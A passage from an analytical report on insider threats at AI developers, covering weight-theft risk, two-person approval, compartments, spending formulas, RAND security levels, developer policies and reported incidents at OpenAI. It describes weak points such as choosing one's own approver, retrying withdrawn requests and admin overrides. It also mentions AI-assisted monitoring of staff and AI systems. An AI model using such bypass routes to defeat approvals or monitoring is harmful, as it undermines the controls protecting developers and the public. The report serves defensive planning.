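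The developer also has to cap the total across all researchers. If 50 researchers all used their full allowance, 600 gigabytes would leave each year, but RAND suggests an overall limit such as 1% of the model's size, or 10 gigabytes. The experts also disagreed about this measure, which some considered extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Research findings need a different approach, because hundreds of people may need them every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartments, in which each team learns only the findings it needs. If a developer divides 1,000 researchers into ten compartments of 100, it should expect as many insiders as before, but each can take only a tenth of the findings. The expected loss falls by 90% if the compartments are equally valuable and nobody belongs to two of them. It falls by less if one finding improves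 every model the company makes, since many teams will need it.

Compartments also limit the damage that an employee planted by a foreign state can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the main structural defence against such a person, who is hard to detect.

### When a second person must approve

Suppose 200 people can request a copy of the weights, and two of them are insiders who would help each other. If one makes a request and software picks the approver at random from the other 199 people, the chance that it picks his accomplice is 1 in 199, or 0.5%. With k insiders among n people, all willing to help one another, the chance is

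(k − 1) ÷ (n − 1),

so even ten insiders among 200 would have only a 4.5% chance.

If an insider can choose his own approver, he will choose his accomplice, and the chance that the accomplice reviews his request rises from 0.5% to 100%. Collusion is common enough to matter, since 11.5% of the insiders in CERT's analysis worked with at least one other insider. Random assignment can also fail if people can withdraw a request and try again. Over 100 attempts, the insider would have about a 40% chance of drawing his accomplice. The system should therefore keep a record of withdrawn requests, and security staff should ask about them.

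Careless approval is a bigger weakness than collusion, because an engineer who approves dozens of routine requests a week will stop reading them closely. If approvers read 60% of requests properly and recognise 80% of the bad ones they read, they stop 48% of bad requests and let through 52%, which is about 100 times the risk that a random approver is the accomplice. A developer can measure the problem by inserting dummy requests that nobody should approve and counting how many get through.

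Some insiders deceive an honest approver instead. An engineer might say he needs a copy of the weights for a new data centre, and a colleague who knows nothing about the project may believe him. According to prosecutors, Linwei Ding persuaded an intern at Google to scan Ding's badge while Ding was in China. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, and that security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. An insider with a false story then has to convince several people who know different things.

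Administrators may be able to bypass the rule. RAND warns developers about features that force a change through without approval, and about files that people can open without going through the approved software. xAI said that whoever altered Grok's instructions in May 2025 had bypassed the company's review process. If ten of the 200 people can override the rule, any one of them can still take the weights alone, so the developer should calculate the risk from lone insiders for those ten and for any cloud provider staff who have the same power.

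### How much to spend

A safeguard pays for itself on average if

yearly rate × people × average loss × share prevented > yearly cost.

The average loss must cover every incident counted in the rate, and many of them will be minor. If one incident in ten is a theft that costs $1 billion and the rest cost almost nothing, the average loss is about $100 million.

Take a safeguard that costs $2 million a year and prevents half of all incidents among the 100 people who can reach the weights. The cost, the share prevented and the losses are illustrative. The rates run from that of American clearance holders to the top of the working range for AI developers, and include the estimate for the invented developer. The last three columns give the yearly loss that the safeguard prevents:

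| Rate per 1,000 person-years | Average loss $1 million | Average loss $100 million | Average loss $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 (clearance holders) | $30 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.02 (AI developers, proved or admitted) | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 0.5 (the invented developer, corrected for undiscovered incidents) | $25,000 | $2.5 million | $250 million |
| 1.2 (AI developers, highest estimate) | $60,000 | $6 million | $600 million |
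| Break-even rate | 40 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

At an average loss of $1 million, the safeguard costs more than it saves at every rate in the table. It would break even only at a rate of 40 per 1,000, which is more than 30 times the rate of spying at Los Alamos. At $10 billion, it is worth buying at every rate except that of clearance holders, so better data on insiders would be unlikely to change the decision. The rate matters most in the middle column, where the break-even point of 0.4 per 1,000 lies between plausible estimates.

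For most companies, the plausible losses differ between assets by far more than the rates do, so a developer should estimate the loss before putting much effort into refining the rate. A planning document for an unannounced product might be worth $1 million to a competitor. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might cause tens of billions of dollars of harm, most of it to people outside the company. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting such a model, which is an argument for outside rules.

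The share prevented is also uncertain, and nobody has measured it for most of these safeguards. Each additional dollar usually adds less to it than the one before. Suppose the developer spends another $2 million and the share prevented rises from 50% to 60%. With an average loss of $100 million, the extra money prevents only $1.2 million of losses a year even at the highest rate in the table, so it is not worth spending, although the first $2 million was.

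There are two reasons to spend more than the formula suggests. First, a company that one theft could destroy may reasonably pay more than its average loss, just as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average cost of fires. Second, RAND points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outside attackers who pose as employees or take over their devices. The formula should therefore include those attacks when it is used to set a budget for the measures.

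### What developers are asked to do

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Treatment of insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic training and access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Outside the threat model |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat programme, limits on access, approval by two people |
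| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A more advanced programme and occasional integrity tests |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone near the stored weights |

A developer at the second level could resist most professional hackers even if hundreds of its engineers could copy the weights. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The third level calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It also calls for outside testers who are given an employee's login and try to steal the weights with it.

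RAND's experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed more as the levels rose. The levels are expert judgements about what ought to work, and RAND does not estimate what share of insider incidents each would prevent. A developer using the levels in the spending formula has to estimate that share itself.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard protects models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats that standard covers. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, so the exclusion covered the people best placed to take the weights.

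It is unclear whether the exclusion still applies. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, but its table of planned safeguards neither repeats nor withdraws the exclusion. The policy does address insiders with the most access when it discusses much more capable AI, such as models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers. It recommends that developers of such models show that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access" could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

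Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally, because competitors might not follow them. Its narrower plan for that stage is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Such monitoring may detect a theft only after the files have been taken.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to set a security goal that covers insider threats. The measures it lists include training in how to recognise insider threats and background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights, but it does not limit the number of people with access.

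California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. Each developer chooses its own level of protection, but the state can fine a developer that ignores its framework. The law also requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A quiet theft by an employee might never reach the state's records, so the law will do little to improve estimates of how often such thefts happen.

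### What developers are doing

Access to research inside OpenAI has reportedly been broad. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the company's practices said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access to it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

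OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights or critical details about its models. Both accounts could be true, since the company may guard its weights closely while thousands of people can read about its methods. If 2,500 people (an illustrative number) could open the shared repository, a rate of 0.5 incidents per 1,000 people a year would mean 1.25 incidents a year in that group, compared with 0.05 in a group of 100 who could reach the weights.

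The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, because an intruder would not have known where to look, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge against him. A developer that gives staff such a tool should assume that anyone who can use it can find anything it can open.

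Broad access for employees also helps outsiders who break into their accounts. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to several OpenAI employees and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, one person told Reuters.

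*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers think the case shows why AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Limiting access to files would not, by itself, have stopped someone from hiding a recorder in a conference room. RAND's third level includes regular, for example monthly, searches of the premises for unauthorised devices. Monthly searches would find a hidden recorder after about two weeks on average, whereas OpenAI's staff found this one after about two days.

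Developers are also hiring people to look for spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. By mid-November, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and the chip designer Nvidia had hired 16.

Much of that growth matches the companies' own growth. Based on the rough headcounts assumed earlier for the crude rates, Anthropic hired 15 counterintelligence staff per 1,000 employees in 2024 and about eight per 1,000 in both 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's figure rose from three to four. Hiring is also poor evidence of how common insider threats are, because a company may hire after a scandal elsewhere or because investors expect it.

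The salaries do provide a cost for the spending formula. Ma reports that most are between $200,000 and $500,000, so Anthropic's 33 hires cost roughly $7 million to $17 million a year. If the hires prevent a fifth of incidents among 4,000 staff, then at the crude rate of 0.12 per 1,000 they would prevent about one incident every ten years. The average loss per incident would have to be about $120 million to justify the midpoint of that cost range. At a rate of 1.2 per 1,000, a loss of $12 million would be enough.

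RAND's third level would cost more. It calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A developer with 3,000 staff would need 150 people, who would cost about $50 million a year at the same salaries, though most of them would work on defending against outside attackers.

### What the safeguards cost besides money

Lost research time can cost more than the security team. If new procedures take 15 minutes from each working day of 3,000 people, the developer loses the work of about 94 full-time staff. At $500,000 each, that is $47 million a year. The same procedures for 100 people would cost about $1.6 million. It therefore makes sense to apply the strictest rules to a small group and as few rules as possible to everyone else.

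Restricting access is easier with weights than with research findings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels that cover findings and build on RAND's levels for weights. They expect the third level to constrain work noticeably, and the fourth and fifth to change how the whole organisation operates. The fourth includes rules on foreign travel, reviews of social media posts and a duty to report relationships. The fifth could require staff to live on site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict measures improve security and cost a great deal, but disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost at a given company.

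Competition makes developers reluctant to accept delays. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders as well as outside attackers.

Distrust can also make the safeguards less effective. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues who see the security team as hostile may not report what they notice. If they would otherwise have reported all of these cases, and distrust prevented half of the reports, the developer would lose a warning in about 20% of cases. New monitoring software that caused this distrust and caught another 15% of cases would leave the developer worse off.

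Whistleblowers risk being mistaken for thieves, because an employee who gathers documents to show that a model is dangerous leaves much the same trail in the company's logs as one who steals them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at their second level, before most measures against insiders. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a choice of who receives a report. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the authorities about catastrophic risks. A developer can reduce this risk further by having someone outside the security team decide whether an employee who accessed documents was making a protected report.

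Small access groups can also make it easier for managers to hide problems from their own staff. Anthropic says it will share unredacted versions of its model risk reports with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version is misleading. Cutting that group to 50 would reduce the risk of a leak, but fewer people could notice if the company left out something important.

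### When to revise the estimate

The parts of the estimate change at different speeds, so they need different schedules. A reasonable plan would be:

| When | What to revise |
|---|---|
| Every three months | The size of each access group, including contractors and anyone who can bypass approval |
| Every six months | Screening of people with access to the weights, and results from dummy requests and decoy files |
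| Every year | The rate, using the new incidents and person-years, and the share of incidents discovered |
| Before each major model | The loss if someone stole or sabotaged it |

Any confirmed incident in the developer's own workforce should prompt an immediate revision, as should a round of dismissals, a rise in approaches to staff by outsiders, or a deal that gives a partner access to the weights. So should a failed test, such as a dummy request that most approvers let through, because it means that the share of incidents prevented is lower than assumed in the budget.

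News from other companies usually calls for a smaller adjustment. Adding one more alleged incident at the five AI developers, or removing Alfozan's case if a jury acquits him in the trial due to begin in January 2027, would change the crude rate by only about 0.02 per 1,000 person-years, too little to alter many decisions. Evidence of a new method, such as using AI tools to search for secrets, may matter more, because the method can change how many people are able to take something valuable.

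A developer should not rush to remove a safeguard after a year without incidents. After a third year with none, the invented developer's corrected estimate would fall from about 0.53 to 0.39 per 1,000, just below the break-even rate of 0.4 for an average loss of $100 million. But if the safeguard was in place that year and prevented half of all incidents, the rate without it would be higher than the estimate. The developer should record when each safeguard began and adjust the data from later years for its effect before deciding whether to keep it.
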